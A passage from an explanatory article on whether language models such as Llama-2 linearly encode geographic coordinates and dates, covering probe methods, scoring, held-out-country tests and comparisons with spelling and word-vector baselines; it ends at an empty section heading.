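# Linear representations of space and time in language models, and whether models use them

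## Activations, linear probes, and the difference between encoding and use

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can record and search for patterns. A weighted sum of the numbers computed for the name "Los Angeles" gives a fair estimate of the city's latitude, and a different weighted sum of the numbers for a song title gives a fair estimate of the song's release year. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted such sums using tens of thousands of places, people, artworks and headlines in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. It is much less clear whether a model uses this information when it produces an answer.

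### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a series of additions. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from the current token's position and earlier ones, and a feedforward block, which works on the current position alone. Both blocks compute an update and add it to the vector already there:

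$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the vector for one token after layer $l$, and the other two terms are the updates from the two blocks. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer, and in work on space and time it is usually taken from the residual stream. This vector has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

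Attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Los" cannot depend on the "Angeles" that follows. This is why Gurnee and Tegmark record the activation at the last token of each name. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and unless something cancels that output, it remains available to every later layer, whether or not any of them responds to it. Later layers multiply the stream by their own weight matrices, so a pattern to which those matrices are insensitive will make almost no difference to the model's output.

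### Directions and subspaces

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A quantity lies along a direction in that space if the activation's projection onto the direction rises steadily with the quantity. For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, and three songs from 1960, 1976 and 1986 had the activations (5, 0), (1, 5) and (4, 4). Neither number alone puts the songs in chronological order, but the year lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto that direction is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, which gives 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6 for the three songs. Multiplying these results by ten and adding 1930 gives the years.

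The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that models generally encode features as directions or as flat subspaces spanned by several directions. Its best-known early support came from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Ferrando and colleagues recount that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". They also describe superposition, the conjecture that models represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the features cannot each have their own coordinate, and their directions cannot all be at right angles.

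Some quantities need more than one direction. A place on a map needs a plane because it has both a latitude and a longitude. Days of the week also need a plane, because they have to be arranged in a circle for Sunday and Monday to be neighbours rather than at opposite ends of a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports such circles for weekdays in many but not all layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A probe for a cyclic quantity therefore usually predicts two numbers, the sine and cosine of an angle.

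### Fitting a probe

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from activations. The language model itself stays fixed. The researcher runs every name through it, stores one activation per name for a given layer, and fits the probe to the stored vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}Y$$

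$A$ is the table of activations, with one row per name and one column per coordinate. $Y$ holds the true values, with one column for years or two for latitude and longitude. $W$ has one weight per coordinate for each column of $Y$, so a year probe on the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 weights. The product $AW$ is the set of predictions, and the first term adds up their squared errors. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The expression on the right, in which $I$ is the identity matrix, gives the best weights $\hat{W}$ directly. An offset like the 1930 in the toy example usually enters as one extra constant. The predicted year for a new song is its activation multiplied by $\hat{W}$, and this column of weights is the probe's direction.

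The penalty is there because the coordinates of an activation carry overlapping information, so many different sets of weights fit the training names about equally well. Some of these sets have huge weights that cancel on the training names but give large errors on others. Gurnee and Tegmark choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, picking the value that predicts best on training names left out of the fit. The choice of $\lambda$ may affect more than accuracy. According to the subtitle of *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), "Unregularized Probes Favor Intervention-Unfaithful Features", meaning that a probe with no penalty tends toward features that predict the quantity well but do not behave as expected when a researcher manipulates them.

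A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise its training data, so only its performance on unseen names is informative. Even that may overstate what the probe has learned if the same words appear in training and testing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common check, the control task, in which researchers assign random labels to word types and train the probe on those. A probe that does as well on the random labels as on the real ones was probably memorising words.

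### Two ways to score the predictions

The usual score for a regression probe is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values for which the predictions account:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator sums the probe's squared errors, and the denominator sums the squared errors of someone who guesses the mean $\bar{y}$ every time. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe can do worse than that. Spearman rank correlation looks only at order. It replaces every year by its rank and asks how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Here are three invented probes tested on five songs:

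| True year | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1965 | 1972 | 2000 |
| 1970 | 1968 | 1964 | 2002 |
| 1980 | 1983 | 1981 | 2004 |
| 1990 | 1988 | 1996 | 2006 |
| 2000 | 1996 | 1991 | 2008 |
| $R^2$ | 0.94 | 0.70 | −2.52 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Guessing 1980 every time gives squared errors that sum to 1,000. Probe A's sum to 58, hence 1 − 0.058, or about 0.94. Probe B is off by a few years more and swaps two pairs of neighbours. Probe C gets the order exactly right and the years hopelessly wrong. (For comparison, the best release-year probe on the largest Llama-2 model in Gurnee and Tegmark's main comparison of linear and nonlinear probes reaches an $R^2$ of 0.885.)

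Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) report something like probe C in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets and probed them for nesting depth. On strings unlike those in training, the predictions still correlated with the true depth, but $R^2$ fell below zero. Such a probe has found something that tracks the quantity but fails to convert it into the right units. Reporting only the correlation may therefore make a probe look better than it is, while $R^2$ alone may hide the fact that the predictions still follow the true ordering.

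### What a model encodes and what it uses

An activation *encodes* a quantity if a probe can recover the quantity from it on unseen items. A model *uses* the quantity if the encoded value helps cause the output, so that changing the value changes the answer as the new value predicts. *Pretty Linear Liars* tests this with birth years. The prompt is a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and the next digit gives the decade. If a researcher shifts the encoded year from the 1920s to the 1970s and the model uses it, probability should move from the digit 2 toward the digit 7. An intervention that only made the model's answers worse in general would not show that the model uses the year.

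High probe accuracy shows only that the model's activations encode a quantity. The researcher chooses the quantity, supplies the correct answers and fits the probe's weights, and any of these steps can put structure into the result that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection to their own work, using a hypothetical model that has a separate direction for membership of each country and represents nothing else about location. A probe could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude and longitude, and so place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would score well, but it would have learned the geometry from the coordinates in its training data rather than from the model.

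*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can recover information that a network does not need for its task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed the resulting sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. For one version of the training data they kept only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. Probe accuracy hardly changed. In one network, the probe identified tense 82.8% of the time after past-only training and 82.9% after training on an equally large mixed sample, where a constant guess would score 50%.

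Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers replaced those with random vectors, accuracy for the same network fell to about 63%, but was again nearly equal under both kinds of training. They then built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and inserted a stray "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. These were small recurrent and bag-of-words networks, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the percentages do not carry over to large transformers. The logical point that a probe can detect information the task does not require still applies, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) still cites the paper for it.

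A large language model may be especially likely to encode information that it does not use for a given task. After the last token of a song title, the text could continue with the singer, the lyrics or the year, so training favours an activation that helps predict all of these. The activation may therefore encode the release year when the question is who sang the song, without the year affecting the answer.

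To test whether a model uses what it encodes, researchers intervene on the activations while the model runs. In *ablation*, they remove a direction, a subspace or a neuron (a single unit in a feedforward block) and observe what changes. In *steering*, they add a chosen vector to an activation to shift the encoded value one way. In *activation patching*, they replace part of an activation with the same part from a run on another input. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives an example of patching with months. If the part that carries "two" in "two months after April" is patched into "six months after October", the model should answer "December".

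Such tests have found a difference between encoding and use in domains other than space and time. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks up a probe for true and false statements into many smaller features, then compares the features the probe weights most with those the model's behaviour is most sensitive to. The two lists overlap by about 12%. Ablating features on both lists flips the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that matter only to the probe. A single probe direction can evidently combine features the model uses with others it doesn't.

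A null result also needs careful interpretation, because a model may use a quantity even when ablating the probe's direction has little effect. In the bracket models, Sharma and colleagues could ablate the directions for nesting depth from the residual stream with almost no loss of accuracy. But intervening on the inputs to the attention computation showed that the same directions help determine where attention goes. A model may also use the quantity through a direction other than the probe's. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports this for calendar dates. Removing the probe's direction changed nothing, while removing a different subspace at the same layer destroyed performance.

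### Three sources of temporal information

What a successful probe means also depends on how the time got into the activation.

Some temporal information is *recalled from training*. The title "Bohemian Rhapsody" contains no date, so a probe that recovers its release year must be picking up information stored in the model's weights. The same is true of a historical figure's year of death and a city's coordinates. The sceptical explanation is that the probe exploits associations between words, since names from the same period or region tend to appear near similar words in text.

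Other information is *stated in the prompt*, such as the calendar date in a question about what day falls some weeks later. It is not very surprising that a probe can recover this date, because it is in the input. The interesting question is which form of the date the model uses in the calculation.

A third kind *accumulates over the text*. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences, with no marker at the switch, and probed for the number of sentences since the last switch. That number is not written anywhere in the document, and the model could not have memorised it as a fact about the world. The probe might only be detecting the switch itself, so they repeated the test without the sentences where a switch occurs. The probe could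 still distinguish one sentence after a switch from two sentences after.

*Fresh in memory* reports that activations in a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B encode when the model learned about an entity during training. This timing is a fact about the model's own history, not about the entity's date or the text in the prompt.

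## Reading places and dates from Llama-2

A language model trained only to predict text might learn only a vast collection of correlations between words, or it might learn a compact model of the things the words describe, which researchers call a world model. Gurnee and Tegmark explored the second possibility by trying to extract a map of the world from Llama-2. They released the work in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". Later researchers have reused their data, and some dispute that conclusion.

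### Six lists of names

The data consist of 186,669 names in six lists. The world list has 39,585 cities, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, to leave out those that probably appeared little in the models' training data. The United States list has 29,997 entries and also includes counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York City list has 19,838 entries, including schools, churches, stations and public housing.

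The other three lists concern time. One has 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, with at most 350 from any decade, and the probe predicts the year of death. Another has 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020. The last has 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, and the probe predicts the publication date.

Some names give away the place or date a probe is meant to predict, and Gurnee and Tegmark prepared the data partly to limit this. About a quarter of the world names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe on the last token would have been reading the word "Iowa". They rewrote such names as "Iowa's Dallas County". They also put the creator's name before each title, because many titles are too generic to identify a work. They kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the split between training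 and test data, since a probe could otherwise date one Stephen King novel from the others. The lists are still uneven. They come from English-language sources, and the world list has far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country.

### Accuracy by layer, model size and dataset

Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and through six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family built for research. They fitted a separate ridge probe to the last-token activations for each model, dataset and layer. These are the $R^2$ scores on unseen names for the Llama-2 models, 60% of the way through the layers:

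| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rises smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levels off. This fits earlier findings that, in factual recall, feedforward blocks in the early and middle layers add stored information about a subject at the last token of its name. But even the input to the first layer, which is just a fixed vector for the name's last token, carries some of this information. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) probed that input in Llama-2-7B and got an $R^2$ of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for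 both at a later layer.

Larger models do better on every dataset. The Llama-2 models also do much better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

A probe can score high and still make large errors in degrees or years. In Barenholtz's rerun of the Llama-2-7B probes, the median error was about 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude for places, and 95 years for death dates. The death dates span almost three millennia, so a probe can be off by a century and still account for most of the variation.

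New York City has by far the lowest scores, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of its entries are obscure. It also shows the largest relative gain from the smallest model to the largest, and they suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a reason to doubt this. He predicted the same coordinates and dates without a language model, using only counts of the two- to four-character fragments in each name. For New York City this reached an $R^2$ of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The 70B model's score is inside that interval, and the 7B model's is below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and the larger model may just make better use of such cues.

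Spelling is surprisingly informative elsewhere too. It reaches 0.61 for world places, 0.60 for historical figures, 0.46 for US places and 0.45 for headlines, but only 0.16 for songs, films and books. Garg then asks how much of the remaining variation the published probes explain:

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}$$

For Llama-2-70B, this share is 77% for world places, 86% for songs, films and books, 58% for historical figures and 54% for headlines. A better spelling model would lower these shares, but outside New York City the large model's activations clearly carry information that the current spelling model does not capture.

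### Linear and nonlinear probes

Gurnee and Tegmark also trained nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, to check whether the activations contain a quantity in a form that no weighted sum can recover well. Across three models and six datasets, the nonlinear probe did better than the linear one in nine of the eighteen comparisons and worse in the rest. Its largest gain in $R^2$ was 0.020, and its largest loss was 0.097, on headlines in the 7B model. They take this as strong evidence that the representation is linear, or at least that a linear probe can read it.

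The second, weaker claim is safer because a better-regularised nonlinear probe might have found more. On the smallest model, the nonlinear probe must fit more than a million weights from a few tens of thousands of names, and its worse result on headlines looks like overfitting. By contrast, *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes recovered positions more accurately than linear ones in models that had learned a map from descriptions of local spatial relations.

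A linear probe can also succeed when the activations lie along a curve. A spiral staircase rises steadily as it turns, so height alone describes its shape poorly. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for this kind of structure in Llama-2-7B, using 29,503 of the dated works and 17,381 of the US places. Besides the year itself, its probe searches for smooth, curved functions of the year that can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activation's components. Together these functions describe the curve, called a representation manifold, that the activations trace as the year varies. The ordinary year probe recovers one projection of that curve.

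### The effect of the prompt

If training favours activations that suit many possible continuations of the text, asking for a place's location before naming it should make little difference to the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by putting various prompts before each name and refitting the probes.

Asking Llama-2-70B for a place's latitude and longitude, or for a book's release date, made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Hinting that a place was in the United States or New York City also made almost no difference, though it might have helped with names like "City Hall". Putting ten random tokens before the name, drawn afresh each time, reduced accuracy more than expected. Writing names in capitals reduced it less, probably by interfering with how the model assembles a familiar name from its tokens. The only change that notably improved accuracy was probing the full stop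 after a headline instead of the headline's last word. The full stop may hold something like a summary of the sentence before it.

So the location is readable even when the model doesn't need it. The random-token result also shows that the activation at a name can change with context.

### A map or a list of countries

The most important objection to this map remains the one that Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves, about country membership. Suppose a model has a separate direction $u_c$ for each country $c$, all of unit length and at right angles to one another. The activation $a$ for a place contains its own country's direction and no other. Let $\phi_c$ be the average latitude of country $c$. A probe can then use the weights

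$$w = \sum_c \phi_c\, u_c \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w \cdot a = \phi_c$$

for every place in country $c$. All Italian places come out at about 42 degrees north. The activations of this model contain nothing to make Italy closer to Austria than to Chile.

Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz built a predictor that is given only each place's country and outputs the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. Its $R^2$ is 0.96, higher than that of any Llama-2 probe. A score of 0.911 is therefore no evidence against the objection.

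A better test is to remove a country, such as Italy, from the probe's training data and see where the probe places it. If the model has only separate country directions, no training activation has a component along Italy's direction. The ridge penalty would then set the weight along that direction to zero, because a nonzero weight would add to the penalty without reducing the error. The probe would place all Italian locations at the same point, near the centre of the training data.

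Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test for countries, US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They scored it by *proximity error*, because a miss of 500 km matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. If place $i$ has true location $t_i$ and predicted location $p_i$, and $d$ is distance, then

$$\mathrm{PE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j : d(p_j, t_i) < d(p_i, t_i)\,\}$$

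This is the share of the $n$ places whose predictions are closer to the true location of $i$ than the prediction for $i$ is. If the probe puts Boston 300 km from its true position, and 7 of 100 places have predictions within 300 km of the real Boston, the error is 0.07. Random predictions have an average error of 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B, along with those of a similar test that removes one type of entity at a time, such as books.

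| Dataset | Block removed | Error with block in training | Error without block | Error with entity type in training | Error without entity type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
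| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for an unseen country is more than double that for a familiar one, but still far below chance level. For an unseen borough of New York, the error is close to chance level, which is consistent with Garg's doubts about a city map. Model size makes little difference to the error for an unseen country, which is 0.170 in the 7B model and 0.164 in the 70B model, even though the larger model has the higher $R^2$.

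#### Right direction, wrong position

Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the probe's predictions for countries left out of its training. The probe generally put each country in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong coordinates. They think the model has its own coordinate system, and that the probe memorises the conversion to latitude and longitude from its training countries. They call the pattern weak evidence for this, because a hierarchy of membership features could also produce it.

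Suppose a model has features for both Europe and Norway, and a latitude probe starts from a constant of 30 degrees, adds 18 for Europe and adds another 14 for Norway, which gives 62. If Norway is missing from the probe's training data, the probe has no weight for the Norway feature and predicts 48. This is correctly north of the world average, but 14 degrees too low. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, the probe would predict 30. The experiment therefore counts against entirely separate country features, but not against features for overlapping or nested regions.

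Barenholtz made the test harder by removing one continent at a time from the training data. On a random split, the probe on Llama-2-7B reaches an $R^2$ of 0.89 for both coordinates. With whole continents removed, this falls to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the mean. Removing the Americas is a severe test for any linear fit, since it takes away nearly all the far western longitudes. But the error was also large for Europe, with a median of 34 degrees of latitude, or about 3,800 km. The probe could still capture relative position, because $R^2$ falls when a continent is misplaced even if its places are in the right order. To predict actual coordinates, though, it depends heavily on training data from the same region.

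#### Location within a country

A list of countries also doesn't show where a place lies within its country. To test how well the world probe predicts this, Barenholtz subtracted the country averages from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlated what remained. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. He then replaced each prediction with the average prediction for that place's country, which raised $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The within-country variation in the probe's predictions is thus mostly noise.

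The activations contain more geographic information than that probe extracts. Barenholtz removed everything in them that a linear map could predict from a place's country and fitted new probes to the remainder. The new probes' overall $R^2$ was about zero, as expected when country accounts for about 96% of the variation in the coordinates. But within countries, their predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and true longitude at 0.53, so the model must represent more than country membership. This finer structure need not be a continuous map, because features for states and provinces might also produce these correlations.

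#### Entity types and principal components

The same objection can arise for types of place. A model might have one latitude direction for cities and another at right angles to it for lakes, and a probe could add the two. If so, a probe trained without one type should be unable to read that type's latitudes. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, leaving out a type raises the error for world places only from 0.113 to 0.147, and doesn't change it for historical figures. The error rises more for songs, films and books, but the rank correlation stays high, so the order is mostly right and the dates are shifted. The shift is probably because the three kinds of work are not evenly spread over the decades.

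Gurnee and Tegmark also limited how much a probe could memorise by reducing each activation to its leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The refitted probes had a hundredth or a thousandth as many weights. Rank correlation rose quickly as they added components, while $R^2$ rose more slowly. They infer that the ordering in space or time is among the dozen or so largest sources of variation, and that the extra weights mainly convert this ordering to degrees or years.

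This helps answer the objection about memorisation but does little to answer the one about countries. Barenholtz found that country membership accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places, so it too would appear among the leading components.

#### Centuries in place of countries

When a century is left out of the training data, the error of Gurnee and Tegmark's probe rises only from 0.115 to 0.119. This answers the equivalent objection for dates, that a model might have a separate feature for each century. Such features would be enough to predict the year of death with an $R^2$ of almost 1, because the list covers some thirty centuries, but the probe would then place an unseen century in the middle of the dates it was trained on. Neighbouring centuries must therefore share features that the probe can use to place the missing one between them.

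Barenholtz also found that the probe can interpolate between periods in its training data but cannot extrapolate far beyond them. He divided the figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and removed each in turn from the training data. In Llama-2-7B, the median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, 509 years for the earliest and 337 for the latest. Even the interpolation is rough. For people in the 1386–1599 period, the probe's median error was 108 years, while guessing the period's midpoint for everyone would typically be off by about 50. Within a single century, the predicted and true years of death correlate at only 0.12.

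The evidence on places and dates thus favours something between a list of unrelated categories and an accurate map or timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the structure is a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, perhaps a continent, a country and a province. Larger models would have more reference points and more scales. Gurnee and Tegmark also claim that the model uses this system to represent absolute position. A probe could not establish that the model uses it, and their only experiments on use are interventions on a few individual neurons.

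### Later replications

Later work has reproduced the original scores. Garg reran the New York City probe on Llama-2-7B and got an $R^2$ of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219. On the same model, Barenholtz got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for historical figures, where Gurnee and Tegmark had 0.88 and 0.79. His probes on Pythia-2.8B, which used a layer chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.74 for places and 0.70 for figures.

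Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran the broadest test on models newer than Llama-2 in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They probed 17 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt was "The city of" followed by a name, and the probe read the activation at the last token. On unseen cities, $R^2$ ranged from 0.43 to 0.68 for latitude and longitude. $R^2$ fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities.

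These scores are well below the 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2, but the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models. Wu and colleagues used 45 cities, so each probe was trained on about 36, compared with tens of thousands of places in the original experiment. With so few cities from around the world, a test city often has no other city from its country in the training data, which makes the test closer to holding out a country than to a random split. The small sample may also explain why accuracy does not rise with model size. Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.60 for latitude and 0.61 for longitude, while Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.58 and 0.45. The experiment does show that probes can read rough coordinates from many kinds of model, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters.

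Evidence about time in newer models is more indirect. *The Other Mind* (2025) applied linear probes to Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models while they judged how similar two years were. The probes predicted several measures of the distance between the years. In the smaller Llama models, they predicted a logarithmic distance best. In the 8B and 70B models, they predicted a version measured from a reference point about equally well by the last layers. The prompt states the years, so the result is not evidence about whether a model can recall when someone died or a song came out.

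None of these studies tested a model newer than Llama-2 on the six original datasets, so they don't show whether current models would score higher than 0.911 on world places or do better on a country or continent missing from the probe's training data.

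## How much of the map comes from word co-occurrence

Probes can read rough coordinates from Llama-2 and many newer models. This is weak evidence of a world model if a probe can read the same coordinates from co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of which words appear near each other. English texts probably mention Memphis alongside Nashville more often than alongside Chicago, so the counts may contain some geography even if the texts never give coordinates.

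### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, mapped 50 large US cities from newspaper text alone. They used latent semantic analysis, a method that tabulates how often each word occurs in each paragraph and then compresses the table to 300 numbers per word. Cities that appear in similar paragraphs get similar numbers. They placed similar cities close together on a plane and compared the result with the real map. The correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in the cities' positions that the text accounts for, which is roughly 28%, 18% and 8%.

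News stories often open with a city and its state, which might explain the result, so Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the test on a trillion words of web text. They counted how often two of the cities appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32.

Maps of this kind have no compass. The method recovers only relative distances, so it can't tell a correct map from one with north and south swapped. A linear probe avoids the problem because the researcher gives it the true coordinates of the training places. Such help can matter a great deal. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, estimated the positions of the same 50 cities from the same web text, but supplied the coordinates of 1,283 other US places. For each city they took the places most strongly associated with it, dropped the outliers and averaged the coordinates of the rest. The correlation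 was now between 0.78 and 0.91. (They also corrected for how common each name is, so the coordinates may not account for the whole improvement.)

Text contains some information about compass directions. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) scored 25 European capitals by how much closer each name's word vector was to the vector for "North" than to the one for "South", and did the same for "East" and "West", without training a probe. Across eight languages, true latitude accounted for 24% of the variation in the north–south score, and true longitude for 10% of the variation in the east–west score.

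*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth, so the place described need not be real.

### Language models against word vectors on the same cities

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared the early transformer families BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with Word2Vec, a static word embedding (one fixed vector per word). It used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. The score was the percentage by which a probe's average error in kilometres was lower than that of the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates.

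With a linear probe, the reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for the larger BERT model and 36% for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, 67%. The probes usually got the continent about right, but their average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models encode "limited geographic information", and not significantly more than Word2Vec does.

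This comparison has the advantage of using the same cities throughout, but the models learned from different text. The Word2Vec vectors were trained on at least 100 billion words of news, and BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa also did better than the smaller ones, so the result may not extend to a model the size of Llama-2.

### Probing GloVe and Word2Vec

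In the March 2026 version of his paper, Barenholtz applied the ridge probes of the Llama-2 study to two static embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe. Both represent each word with 300 numbers, which training fits to co-occurrence patterns. Neither processes sentences, so anything a probe recovers from them must come from the statistics of the text.

He probed 100 cities on six continents and 194 historical figures, from Homer to Stephen Hawking, with four-fifths of each list for training and the rest for testing. These are the $R^2$ scores on the unseen items:

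| Target | GloVe | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Longitude | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mean annual temperature | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Year the city was founded | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Elevation | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| GDP per capita | −2.58 | −0.97 |
| Population | −2.96 | −1.77 |
| Birth year of historical figures | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.71 to 0.87 for city coordinates, which leaves out the 0.66 for latitude in Word2Vec. The birth-year probes were off by about 350 years on average. They could broadly separate ancient, medieval and modern figures but not date anyone within a period.

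Barenholtz treats the failures on elevation, GDP and population as evidence that a probe cannot extract just any property from word vectors. The population result is unconvincing. Louwerse and Zwaan found that the number of times a newspaper mentions a city correlates with its population at 0.61 to 0.85. Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the populations of thousands of cities from Word2Vec, and its squared error was 63% lower than with shuffled data. Barenholtz's probe had to fit 300 weights to 80 cities, so it may have failed for lack of data, and he cautions that a low score does not show that the information is absent.

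### Comparing the scores with Llama-2

The embedding scores for cities are not far below those for Llama-2, but the two sets of probes had very different material:

| | Barenholtz | Gurnee and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 100 cities | 39,585 cities, natural features and structures |
| Historical figures | 194 | 37,539 |
| Numbers per vector | 300 | 4,096 to 8,192 |
| $R^2$ for places | 0.66 to 0.87 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
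| $R^2$ for year of death | 0.46 to 0.52 | 0.79 to 0.84 |

Barenholtz argues that his small samples probably make the comparison conservative, because a probe with few examples recovers less of the signal. He is probably right about the sample size, but his choice of items may have the opposite effect. He selected cities partly because they were in the embeddings' vocabularies, which he acknowledges may favour easy cases. The Llama-2 list includes many places that texts mention much less often than major cities.

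The scores are also uncertain because the test set is small, and each score for cities is based on only about 20 cities. When Barenholtz repeated the analysis with ten different splits, the average score was 0.74 for latitude and 0.75 for longitude, and no split gave a score below 0.50.

Wu and colleagues' probes of newer language models used 45 cities, a closer match in sample size, and scored 0.43 to 0.68. The embedding probes did about as well or better, but they had roughly twice as many training cities. So it's quite unclear how much a language model's activations add beyond word co-occurrence for well-known cities.

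The gap is wider for historical figures. This may mean that static embeddings contain less of a timeline than of a map, but 194 people are too few to be confident. Barenholtz also lists, but does not test, reasons why a language model might score higher without representing places or dates in a fundamentally different way. It learns from more text, has longer vectors and can use context to tell Paris in France from Paris Hilton.

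### Which words carry the geography

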